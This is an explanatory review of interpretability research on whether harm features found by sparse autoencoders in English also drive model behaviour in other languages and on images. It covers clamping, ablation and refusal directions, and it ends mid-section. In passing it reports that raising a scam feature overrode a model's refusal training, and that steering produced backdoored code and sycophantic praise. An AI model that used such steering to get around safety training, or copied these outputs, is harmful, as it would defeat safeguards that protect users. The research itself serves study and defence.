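# Testing whether harm features found in English text also drive model behaviour in other languages and on images

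## What a harm feature is and how researchers intervene on it

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name, such as a city, a programming error or a threat. A harm feature, broadly, is a pattern that responds to harmful content or requests, or that predicts a harmful answer. Researchers use the term differently. In one study the feature becomes active on text about scams, and in another it separates the requests that a model refuses from those it answers.

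Most of this work starts from English text. The same patterns often become active on the same subject in Japanese or in a photograph, but that doesn't show that they affect the model's output in the same way there. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the pattern while the model runs and examining the output.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

For every token, the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a vector that stands for the token, and each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

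x after layer n = starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

An activation is the set of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because each layer adds its output to it, so a vector that a researcher adds reaches later layers in the same way as the model's own outputs.

A single number in an activation seldom means anything on its own. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each concept is spread across many of a model's units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Researchers usually work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that a model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

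A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and their formulas serve well as the standard case. An encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, the dot product wᵢ · x measures how well the activation matches it, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. With a negative offset, a feature stays at zero until the match is good enough. A decoder then rebuilds the activation out of the active features:

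x̂ = a + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream (taken here to have length one), and a is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty drives most strengths to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and x̂ accounted for at least 65% of the variance of x. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, accounted for the rest, up to 35%.

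The features of a trained SAE come without labels. Researchers name each one after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with help from another language model, and the name can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, gives the example of the paper's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge. In Anthropic's own automatic rating, the median text that activates this feature was irrelevant to the bridge, so the label fits only when the feature is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. The critique also found that only 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest SAE had a counterpart in the list for the largest. As a commenter objected, this compares the published lists and not the SAEs themselves, so it probably understates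 the overlap. Even so, a second SAE trained on the same model may not contain the same harm feature.

### Directions from a difference of means

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which needs no SAE. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, one with the property of interest and one without, records the activations on both, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean activation on the first set − mean activation on the second set

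If activations on harmful prompts average (4, 1) and those on harmless prompts average (1, 1), the direction v is the difference, (3, 0). The dot product of a new activation with v roughly measures how strongly the property is present.

An SAE learns its features from large amounts of unlabelled text, and a researcher must then find the relevant one. A difference-of-means direction is computed from two sets of prompts that the researcher has already labelled, so it contains everything that separates the sets on average. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or ruder, the direction reflects length and rudeness too. An SAE feature has a threshold and is inactive on most tokens, whereas the dot product with a direction is nonzero on almost every token.

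Researchers disagree about whether SAE features or difference-of-means vectors give better control over behaviour. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which their features had worked and built difference vectors from the one or two examples that had led them to each feature. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead used 144 labelled examples per concept, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and found that difference of means beat SAE features both at detecting concepts and at steering the model towards them. Plain prompting steered better than either. The number of examples may explain much of the disagreement. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since argued, using AxBench's ratings, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

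### Clamping, ablating and adding

Three interventions recur throughout the literature.

To clamp a feature is to fix its strength at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, change one strength in the reconstruction, leave the error as it was, and let the later layers run on the result. The arithmetic reduces to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

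Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero, which gives x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Ablating a unit-length direction r removes the activation's component along r, giving x′ = x − (x · r) r. Adding a direction v means adding a fixed multiple k of it, regardless of the existing activation, which gives x′ = x + k v.

In a toy residual stream with three numbers, a feature has direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), encoder weights equal to d, and an offset of −3. On a first token, the activation is (3, 4, 1). Its dot product with the weights is 5, so the feature's strength is 5 − 3 = 2. On a second token, the activation is (1.8, 2.4, 2) and the dot product is 3, so the strength is 3 − 3 = 0, even though the activation still has a component of 3 along d.

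| Intervention | First token, strength 2 | Second token, strength 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 1) | (1.8, 2.4, 2) |
| Clamp the feature to 5 | (4.8, 6.4, 1) | (4.8, 6.4, 2) |
| Ablate the feature | (1.8, 2.4, 1) | (1.8, 2.4, 2) |
| Ablate the direction d | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Add 2d | (4.2, 5.6, 1) | (3, 4, 2) |

Clamping sets the feature to the same strength on both tokens, so it moves the second token further than the first. Adding moves both by the same amount. Ablating the feature removes only the 2 units in the encoder's output for the first token and does nothing on the second, while ablating the direction removes everything along d on both. Seeing little change after ablating an SAE feature therefore doesn't show that the direction has no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers can also clamp a feature to a negative strength, which an encoder never produces, to push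 the activation the opposite way along dᵢ.

### How an image reaches a feature learned from text

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. Designers connect the two with either projection layers or cross-attention modules, as *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) sets out. Cross-attention lets the language model consult the image's vectors from inside its own layers. Projection is easier to follow and matters more here. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector v for each. These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, so a learned matrix P converts them:

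e = P v

If P has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it turns the two-number vector (1, 2) into the three-number vector (1, 2, 3). The converted vectors then enter the input sequence as if they were tokens. The model that Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built for *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* turns a picture into 256 vectors and places them before the words of the user's question.

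From there on, each patch has its own residual stream, and the layers add to it just as they do for words. An SAE's encoder accepts any vector of the right length, so it will compute feature strengths for a patch of a photograph even if the SAE was trained only on text. Whether those strengths mean anything is an open question.

Features found in text often respond to matching images too, though not everywhere in the network and not in every model. Venhoff and colleagues kept both the image encoder and a small Gemma 2 model unchanged and trained only the matrix between them. They then applied SAEs trained on text to the image positions and asked GPT-4o whether the labels of the strongest features matched the picture. The labels mostly did not match in the early layers, but the match rose steeply in later layers and levelled off about two thirds of the way through. *Probing the Representational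 Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active features for pictures and for text of the same object class in LLaVA 1.5, another vision-language model, and found that they overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper presents this result as preliminary and qualitative.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reproduced the late alignment in Gemma but did not find it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the text SAEs rebuilt the image vectors badly at every depth. To fix this, they trained the matrix with an extra penalty for image vectors that the text SAE could not rebuild. They then subtracted or added the text directions of everyday objects at the patches where the objects appeared, and had a language model score the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2. With the extra penalty, the average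 score was 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing one. Without it, the same procedure and image encoder gave 0.22 and 0.06. So a text feature can have a causal effect on how a model describes a picture, but in this experiment the effect depended heavily on how the designers had connected the image encoder to the language model. The study's closest test of harm is a single example, in which a direction for danger changed the answer to whether a dog was safe to approach from yes to no.

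### Where the question came from

Interest in features that cross languages and media owes much to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on 21 May 2024 and reissued as a preprint in May 2026. The SAEs were trained only on text, which included no conversations in chat-assistant format, but their features also responded to such conversations and to images. The evidence on languages comes from a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and in every example this feature had the highest average activation. It was also the top feature for a photograph of the bridge, after the team excluded features that were also active on an unrelated picture. They did this because some features fired strongly on many images regardless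 of content.

The paper also describes a set of "safety-relevant" features, which are plausibly connected to ways AI systems may cause harm. The table lists the main ones other than the deception features. The steering examples are in English, including those for the deception features.

| Feature | Shown active on images or in other human languages | Prompt for the steering example | Effect of raising the feature |
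|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Images of people bypassing security measures | Program in C | Writes code with a memory bug |
| Backdoors in code | Images of hidden cameras, hidden recorders and a USB drive inside jewellery | Code | Writes a backdoor |
| Errors in code | Neither | Program in Python | Reports an error in correct code |
| Awareness of gender bias | Neither | English sentence about a nurse | Favours "she" and discusses the profession's history |
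| Hatred and slurs | Neither | Not printed; output in English | Alternates racist abuse with self-condemnation |
| Sycophantic praise | Neither | English claim to have coined a proverb | Lavish, false praise |
| Scam emails | Neither | English request for an email asking for money | Writes a scam email it would otherwise refuse to write |
| Biological weapons | Neither | No steering example | None reported |

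Only two of these features have evidence from images, which the team chose by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. None has an example in a human language other than English, though the feature for code errors covers Python, C and Scheme. Another feature, active on texts about drugs, violence and abuse, contributed most to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make an illegal drug, but that result is an estimate of the feature's influence on one English prompt and did not come from an intervention.

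The steering effects are real, and some are striking. For example, raising the scam feature overrode training that normally makes the model decline. But the results are only illustrations, because the paper typically prints one default output and one altered output per feature and gives no success rate over a set of prompts. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic calls the features multimodal and multilingual and says that manipulating them shows that they causally shape the model's behaviour. The paper supports both claims, but with different experiments. Outside English, the researchers recorded activations without intervening, and they intervened on harm features only in English text or code.

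*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports no experiment that raises the backdoor feature while the model processes a photograph, or the scam feature while it answers a request in Korean, and measures the effect on its output. The paper leaves open whether a harm feature that activates on an image or a non-English sentence affects the model's answer, and whether it does so in the same way as in English.

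## What an intervention shows that co-activation does not

Earlier layers determine when a feature becomes active, and later layers determine how its activity affects the answer. SAE training does not take into account what later layers do with a feature. So a researcher who finds a feature that is active on scam emails in both English and Korean has learned something about when it becomes active, but nothing about how it affects the model's answers in either language.

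### Activation and effect as separate quantities

Take one feature and one language, L. To measure the input side, a researcher collects harmful texts in L, pairs them with harmless texts of similar topic, length and format, and compares how often the feature is active:

A(L) = share of harmful texts that activate the feature − share of matched harmless texts that activate it

If the feature is active on 80% of the harmful Japanese texts and 10% of the harmless ones, A(Japanese) is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Co-activation means A is clearly above zero in both English and Japanese. The subtraction rules out a feature that is active on every text, which has a high activation rate in all languages but an A of zero.

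To measure the output side, the researcher runs the same prompts in L with and without the intervention and compares the behaviour of interest, for example how often the model refuses:

B(L) = share refused with the intervention − share refused without it

If the model normally refuses 5% of a set of harmless Japanese requests, and 45% once the feature is clamped to a high value, B(Japanese) is the difference, 0.4. Both runs have to be in the same language because models refuse at different rates in different languages even without the clamp. Comparing a clamped Japanese run with a clamped English run would mix that difference with the effect of the clamp.

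The interventions test different things. For a small change, the effect on a behavioural score is roughly

change in score ≈ (new strength − old strength) × s

where s is the amount by which the score changes when one unit of the feature's direction enters the residual stream. With a natural strength f, clamping the feature to c gives (c − f) × s. Adding k units of the direction gives k × s, and ablating gives −f × s, which is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose s is 0.1. A feature with strength 2 lowers the score by 0.2 when ablated. A feature with strength 0 changes nothing when ablated, but clamping it to 5 still raises the score by 0.5. Both f and s can differ between languages, which gives four cases for a feature that is active on harmful English text:

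| On harmful Japanese text, the feature is | Later layers respond to its direction there | Co-activation with English | Effect of ablating | Effect of clamping high or adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active | No | Yes | None | None |
| Inactive | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Inactive | No | No | None | None |

Co-activation can't distinguish between the top two rows. The third row covers a feature that never fires on Japanese text but may still push the answer if a researcher forces it on. That result would show that later layers can use the direction in Japanese, but not that the model does so when it reads Japanese. The formula is an approximation because later layers are not linear, so a large push can have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of many small ones.

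Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, make a similar distinction between input features and output features. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output stage. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they force the feature on while the model continues a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and measure how far the highest-ranked token on the list rises in rank and probability. In samples from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in late layers had the reverse. Few features scored high on both.

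One feature in the study was active on the word "primary" and had an output score close to zero. Forcing it on strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. Another feature had an input score of zero, but at the right strength it made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Anyone judging the two features by the texts that activate them would have thought the first was the better tool.

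Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench by a factor of two to three over AxBench's published results. Compared with their own runs without the selection, the gain was 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. Output scores also depend on particular words appearing in the output, so a feature that changes a decision, such as whether to refuse, could have a low score.

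### Why a co-active feature can have no effect

The simplest reason a feature can activate without affecting behaviour is that no later layer uses it. A later layer multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix W. If W d = 0 for the feature's direction d, then W(x + k d) = W x for every k, so clamping the feature at any strength leaves the layer's output unchanged. An SAE will still learn a feature for such a direction if it helps reconstruct the activation.

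In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features that tracked a concept closely but had no visible effect on the model's output. They trained transformers on artificial languages, including a fragment of English grammar and a language of arithmetic expressions, and then trained SAEs on the models' activations. One feature was active only on adjectives. Clamping it to values across its whole range, positive and negative, left the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the output almost unchanged. Another was active exactly when an arithmetic sequence needed one more expression to be complete. The team gave the model four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and it wrote exactly that many at every clamp value. These models had only two blocks, so the result gives no estimate of how common such features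 are in a large model.

Several features may also carry the same information. If five features encode that a request is dangerous, ablating one leaves four, so ablating one may have little effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested a group of features on a task where Gemma 2 had to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. They picked nine features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts. Ablating all nine together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activation rates and strengths left it at 93.6% on average. The experiment doesn't establish that any one of the nine was necessary, and ablating them one at a time might have had very little effect.

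A feature may also be active in both languages because it responds to a shared surface cue rather than to harm. For example, a harmful request in Korean may contain the same chemical formula, web address or brand name as its English counterpart, or end with the same instruction to answer step by step. Clamping a feature for such a cue may have no effect on refusal. Comparison with matched harmless texts reveals this problem only if those texts also contain the cue. Text features can also activate on images for reasons unrelated to harm.

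Finally, later layers may use the same feature differently in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues tested this by ablating a feature on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed on each prompt. If a feature had one fixed effect, the changes would all point in the same direction, but they rarely did. In each SAE, 1,167 to 7,715 of the features chosen for their role in recalling which country a city is in had enough data to test, and 5 to 14 of these had a single consistent direction of effect. In a word-translation task, none of the 57 features selected across three SAEs had a consistent direction, although ablating each SAE's selected features together lowered accuracy more than ablating matched random features.

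This is evidence that a feature's effect on the output depends on context, but it should be interpreted carefully for harm features. To refuse in Korean, a model has to raise the probability of different tokens than it does in English, so a feature with exactly the same behavioural effect in both languages would look inconsistent in these token scores. A test of causal transfer therefore has to compare behaviour, such as whether the model refused.

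### *Recurrence Is Not Enough*

The most direct measurement of how often recurring features fail an intervention test comes from work on translation. Xinwei Wu and others had earlier found features in Gemma 2 that activate just before the model translates, and had shown that intervening on them improves or worsens the translations. They used only English prompts and translations from English. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features keep their effect when the languages change.

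The search for features covered four settings: English to Chinese with an English prompt, Chinese to English with a Chinese prompt, and Chinese to Japanese with a prompt in either Chinese or English. The Chinese-to-Japanese setting with a Chinese prompt contains no English. To qualify in a setting, a feature had to be active at a key position in the prompt in more than 60% of cases, with a high average strength. Ablating it also had to shift the model's activation along nearly the same line each time. The search used 98 example texts and left 862 for testing.

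In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, between 42 and 83 features qualified in each setting, and 22 qualified in all four. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, between 45 and 206 qualified in each setting, and 22 again qualified in all four, which the paper calls a coincidence. These features are strong candidates by the usual standard of co-activation. However, the search measured each feature's activation rate, not the difference A, so it did not require a feature to be less active on other tasks. A feature that is active at the end of any instruction could therefore have passed.

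The team then intervened on each feature at the last token of the prompt, ablating it or doubling its strength, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Doubling a feature that makes the model translate should raise the score, and ablating it should lower it. In each model, the team found one feature out of 22 that had these effects consistently and strongly. These were feature 5717 at layer 10 of Gemma 2, written (L10, 5717), and (L20, 2456) in Gemma 3.

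Comparing (L10, 5717) with (L25, 348), another of Gemma 2's 22 features, shows why the team needed both interventions. The entries are changes in COMET from unmodified scores between 62 and 69.

| Setting | (L10, 5717) doubled | (L10, 5717) ablated | (L25, 348) doubled | (L25, 348) ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English prompt | +4.61 | −5.85 | −1.96 | −8.82 |
| Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | +2.33 | −0.49 | −19.72 | +2.96 |
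| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | +5.22 | −3.96 | −4.52 | −8.74 |
| Chinese to Japanese, English prompt | +3.66 | −4.79 | −8.70 | −12.07 |

Removing (L25, 348) damages translation more than removing (L10, 5717) in three of the four settings, so ablation alone would suggest that it is the more important translation feature. But doubling it makes translations worse in all four settings, by almost 20 points in one. By the approximation given earlier, ablating a feature changes the score by −f × s and doubling it by +f × s, so the two effects should be roughly equal and opposite. (L10, 5717) comes close to that in three settings, but in those same settings a change to (L25, 348) in either direction lowers quality. Translation seems to depend on this feature staying near its normal level, which is different from the feature being a switch for translation.

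Ablation has the opposite effect in the remaining setting, Chinese to English, which is the only one where the model has to write English. Ablating two other late features in Gemma 2, (L24, 8119) and (L25, 14186), also helps in that setting and hurts in the other three. These features may favour output in languages other than English, but the study doesn't test this. A researcher who had ablated (L25, 348) only in the English-to-Chinese setting would have predicted the wrong sign for the effect in Chinese to English.

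Nguyen and colleagues next tested each model's selected feature in 23 settings, the original four plus 19 that added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling Gemma 2's feature (L10, 5717) raised COMET by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and ablating it lowered COMET. In Gemma 3, ablating (L20, 2456) lowered the score in 22 settings and doubling it raised the score in 22. Of those gains, 19 were statistically significant according to the paper's table, though its text gives 18. The exception was Arabic to English with an Arabic prompt, where neither intervention had a significant effect.

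The feature (L10, 5717) appears to affect whether Gemma 2 starts translating more than which words it picks. In the English-to-Chinese setting, the model failed to answer in Chinese 35.6% of the time, for instance by summarising the text in English or offering advice about it. Doubling the feature reduced that share to 21.9%, and ablating it raised the share to 52.9%. Doubling it made little difference to summarising or to tagging names, which the paper takes as evidence that the effect is specific to translation. That evidence is weak, because the model already did so badly at some of these tasks that its performance had little room to fall.

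The contrast between one feature and 21 others is clearest in Gemma 2, where no other feature has the expected signs in all eight measurements. In Gemma 3, six others do, but their effects are smaller. The result for Gemma 3 also depends on the measure. On chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words, doubling (L20, 2456) lowered the score in 10 of the 23 settings. The team tested features only one at a time, so some of the 21 may have an effect together.

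This study concerns translation, and none of its features relate to harm. Its proportion of 1 in 22 is therefore not an estimate of how many harm features affect behaviour, because researchers find harm features by other methods and those features may affect behaviour more or less often. Two of its findings are still relevant to harm features. A feature can recur across prompt, source and target languages, pass a consistency check, and still have little effect or an effect with the wrong sign. A single SAE feature can also keep the same behavioural effect in languages that were not used to find it.

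### What an intervention leaves open

One weakness of interventions is that clamping can put the model in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance r of the origin, and two of them are at (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the second point's first coordinate with that of the first point gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is ordinary on its own. The team also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction and changes along a difference of means, and found a measurable gap for each.

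Clamping a feature can put the model in an unnatural state. This doesn't undermine claims about behaviour if later layers ignore the difference, but it does if the state triggers computations that the model doesn't otherwise use. Grant and colleagues show in small constructed examples that such computations can produce exactly the behaviour a researcher expected. The risk is greatest when a feature never fires in the language under test, which is also when clamping seems most useful. If strongly clamping such a feature makes a model refuse harmless requests in Swahili, the feature's direction can cause refusal in Swahili, but the model may never use it that way on its own.

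A null result is no easier to interpret. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, normally produce much of the model's preference for the right name. Removing all three lowers that preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. A backup head can also look irrelevant while the main heads are still in place. A harm feature could look irrelevant for the same reasons, and a model might have such backups in one language but not in another.

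There is a dispute about how this compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active after the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were at work all along and pushing the other way. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most in steps, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite answer. Over that range, the contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

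contribution = own part + γ × signal

A component with a negative slope (γ) opposes the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The team had selected components tied to words for truth and falsity, so this proportion is weak evidence about models in general. Ahmad and colleagues also found opposing components in GPT-2 small on the name task.

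Ablating a feature measures its net effect after the rest of the network has responded. Suppose a feature adds 3 points to a refusal score and a later component subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the score falls by 1. This correctly measures how much refusal changes without the feature, but understates the 3 points the feature was contributing. If the opposing component is weaker in Korean, the feature will appear to matter more there even if it still adds 3 points.

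An intervention can also give a null result because it changes the feature in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which an SAE feature matched a known concept but pointed in the opposite direction. Increasing the feature pushed the output below zero, and because the model's last step sets negative values to zero, the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

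Even a large, natural-looking effect on refusal doesn't establish what a feature represents. A model may refuse because it treats a request as harmful, or because something has made it more likely to produce the words of a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests and another from the difference between refused and accepted ones. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of a set of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%, so counting refusals would hardly have distinguished the two directions.

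To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Yet the harmfulness direction led the model to refuse when it was answering the request rather than judging it. A direction that only favoured refusing words could not easily do both, so Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

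Researchers have shown that intervening on refusal directions taken from English also changes refusal rates in other languages, but this alone doesn't show that the model's judgement of harm has changed. To test that, they would have to ask the model in each language whether a request is harmful, with and without the intervention.

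## Setting up the test: the feature, the inputs and the strength of the intervention

Suppose a researcher has found an SAE feature that makes a model refuse more often in English, and wants to know whether it does the same in Hindi. Before looking at any Hindi output, the researcher should decide which feature to use, which prompts to run, and where in the network and how strongly to intervene. Any of these choices can produce false evidence of transfer or hide real transfer.

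### Choosing the feature in English and keeping it

To test whether a feature found in English also drives refusal in Hindi, a researcher has to keep the feature chosen on English data. Searching again in Hindi tests only whether some feature raises refusal there, and it may be a different one. A second search can also produce false positives. If 300 features have no effect in Hindi and the researcher tests each at the usual 5% threshold, about 15 will appear to have an effect by chance.

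Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, followed this rule for a harmless behaviour, translation. They found their features using only English-to-Chinese examples, then strengthened two of them while the model translated into Japanese, Russian and Arabic as well. Strengthening one of these features reduced the share of unfaithful outputs from 30.8% to 17.9% in Japanese and from 42.5% to 29.5% in Arabic.

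Finding a good harm feature in English is hard because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ran 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and kept every feature whose average strength differed between the two halves by more than 0.1. This left 25 features that were stronger on harmful prompts and 50 that were stronger on harmless ones. A feature for poisons can pass this test even if it responds both to questions about how to poison someone and to news reports of poisonings.

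A feature's label isn't enough to identify it as a harm feature either. *SAFER* (2025) lists a feature named "harmful or unsafe content" whose automatic explanation describes texts that stress avoiding harm and promoting respect and consent. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a language model to sort features by their written explanations, with instructions to count both violent content and refusals as related to safety. That may suit the paper's purpose, but raising a feature for violence and raising one for refusal could have opposite effects on the model's behaviour.

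The remedy is a contrast set that includes neutral talk about harm, such as news reports, history, and questions from people trying to protect themselves. *REINS* (2026), a method for strengthening refusal, goes a step further. It scores each feature by

score = average on refusals − the larger of (average on neutral text, average on the model's normal answers to harmful prompts)

In an invented example, one feature averages 5 on refusals, 1 on neutral text and 4.5 on normal answers to harmful prompts, so it scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. It responds to the dangerous subject and is nearly as active when the model complies as when it refuses. A second feature averages 4, 0.5 and 0.3 on the same three sets, so it scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Ranking the features only by their average on refusals would wrongly put the first one on top.

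Even a clean contrast shows only when a feature is active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, steering with the features that had the highest statistical scores did not work best. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore selects features in two stages. It ranks them by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then clamps each one on held-out prompts and discards those that barely change the model's next-token probabilities. For a refusal feature, the researcher would instead count refusals in the second stage, on English prompts that the first stage didn't use.

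A feature isn't preferable just because it is active in many languages. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), features for API references, structured text and scientific concepts were among the most active in nearly all of the ten languages, with or without the instruction under study. The paper treats these features as redundant and does not use them for steering.

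### English-only and multilingual dictionaries

Most public SAEs learned their features from mainly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that this makes steering brittle in other languages, because features that are rare in English are weak or missing. The team trained two sets of SAEs for each of two models, one on English Wikipedia and one on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with the same settings and the same amount of text. They used the SAEs to try to switch each model's output from the prompt's language to another. For each model, the table gives results at one of the layers the paper recommends.

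| Model and task | Outputs in the intended language: multilingual SAE | Same: English-only SAE | Meaning score: multilingual SAE | Same: English-only SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, translation | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, summaries | 48.3% | 42.9% | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 30.5% | 44.5% | 30.5 | 27.2 |

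The multilingual SAEs do slightly better on Gemma. On Llama, the English-only SAEs put more outputs in the intended language but score lower on meaning, while two layers earlier the summaries show the opposite on both measures. These differences are too small or mixed to support the strong version of the claim. The paper also finds that Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, almost never produced the intended language, and attributes this partly to English-heavy training. But the paper's own English-only SAEs worked on that model, so training on English can't be the whole explanation.

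The translation feature that Nguyen and colleagues found to work in all 23 of Gemma 2's language settings is a direct counter-example, because it came from a dictionary trained mainly on English. The number of features a dictionary allows to be active at once may matter as much as the languages it was trained on. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a sparser dictionary of the same size for Gemma 3, they found only four candidate features, about a tenth as many as in the dictionary they used.

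All of this evidence concerns translation or output language, not harm. Still, an English-trained dictionary is good enough to show that transfer occurs. If the feature has no effect in Hindi, the dictionary may be the cause, so the researcher should repeat the test with a multilingual SAE or with a difference-of-means direction, which needs no dictionary.

### Writing the same request in two languages

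The cleanest inputs are parallel, with the same request in every language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses inputs from FLORES+ and Belebele, two public collections in which each item has the same content in every language. With such items, a difference between English and Hindi can't come from the Hindi prompts having milder content.

Translation errors can make a harm feature seem not to transfer to another language. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, took English phrases that strongly activated features of Gemma 2, machine-translated them into nine languages, and measured the features again. Activations were lower in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. They acknowledge that translation errors can also distort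 the comparison, particularly in the languages with less data. If a mistranslated request is no longer harmful, a harm feature should stay inactive even if it does transfer.

Back-translation is an easy first check. A second system translates the Hindi back into English, and the researcher compares the result with the original. This catches lost negations and dropped sentences, but it can miss Hindi that is stiff, over-formal or ambiguous, because a good translator will turn it into clear, natural English. A speaker of the language should therefore read each prompt and judge whether it asks for the same thing, is about as harmful, and sounds like something a person would write. The harmless prompts in the contrast set need the same checks, or the feature may separate good Hindi from bad Hindi rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones.

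Even accurate translations carry over English examples and English ways of asking. A scam in Hindi may involve a different payment system and a different pretext, and many Hindi insults have no English equivalent. So the test also needs a second set of prompts that speakers wrote in Hindi, with harmless counterparts by the same writers, although their content won't exactly match the English prompts. If the feature works on the translated prompts but not on those written in Hindi, it may be responding to traces of English in the translation.

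### Three places where harm can sit in an image prompt

With pictures, the researcher has to decide where the harm is, because a text-derived feature could respond for different reasons in each case:

- Harm shown in the picture: a photograph of an assault with the request "Describe this image."
- Harm stated in the text: a request for a scam email beside a photograph of a lake.
- Harm only in the combination: a photograph of banknotes with the question "How do I print more of these?"

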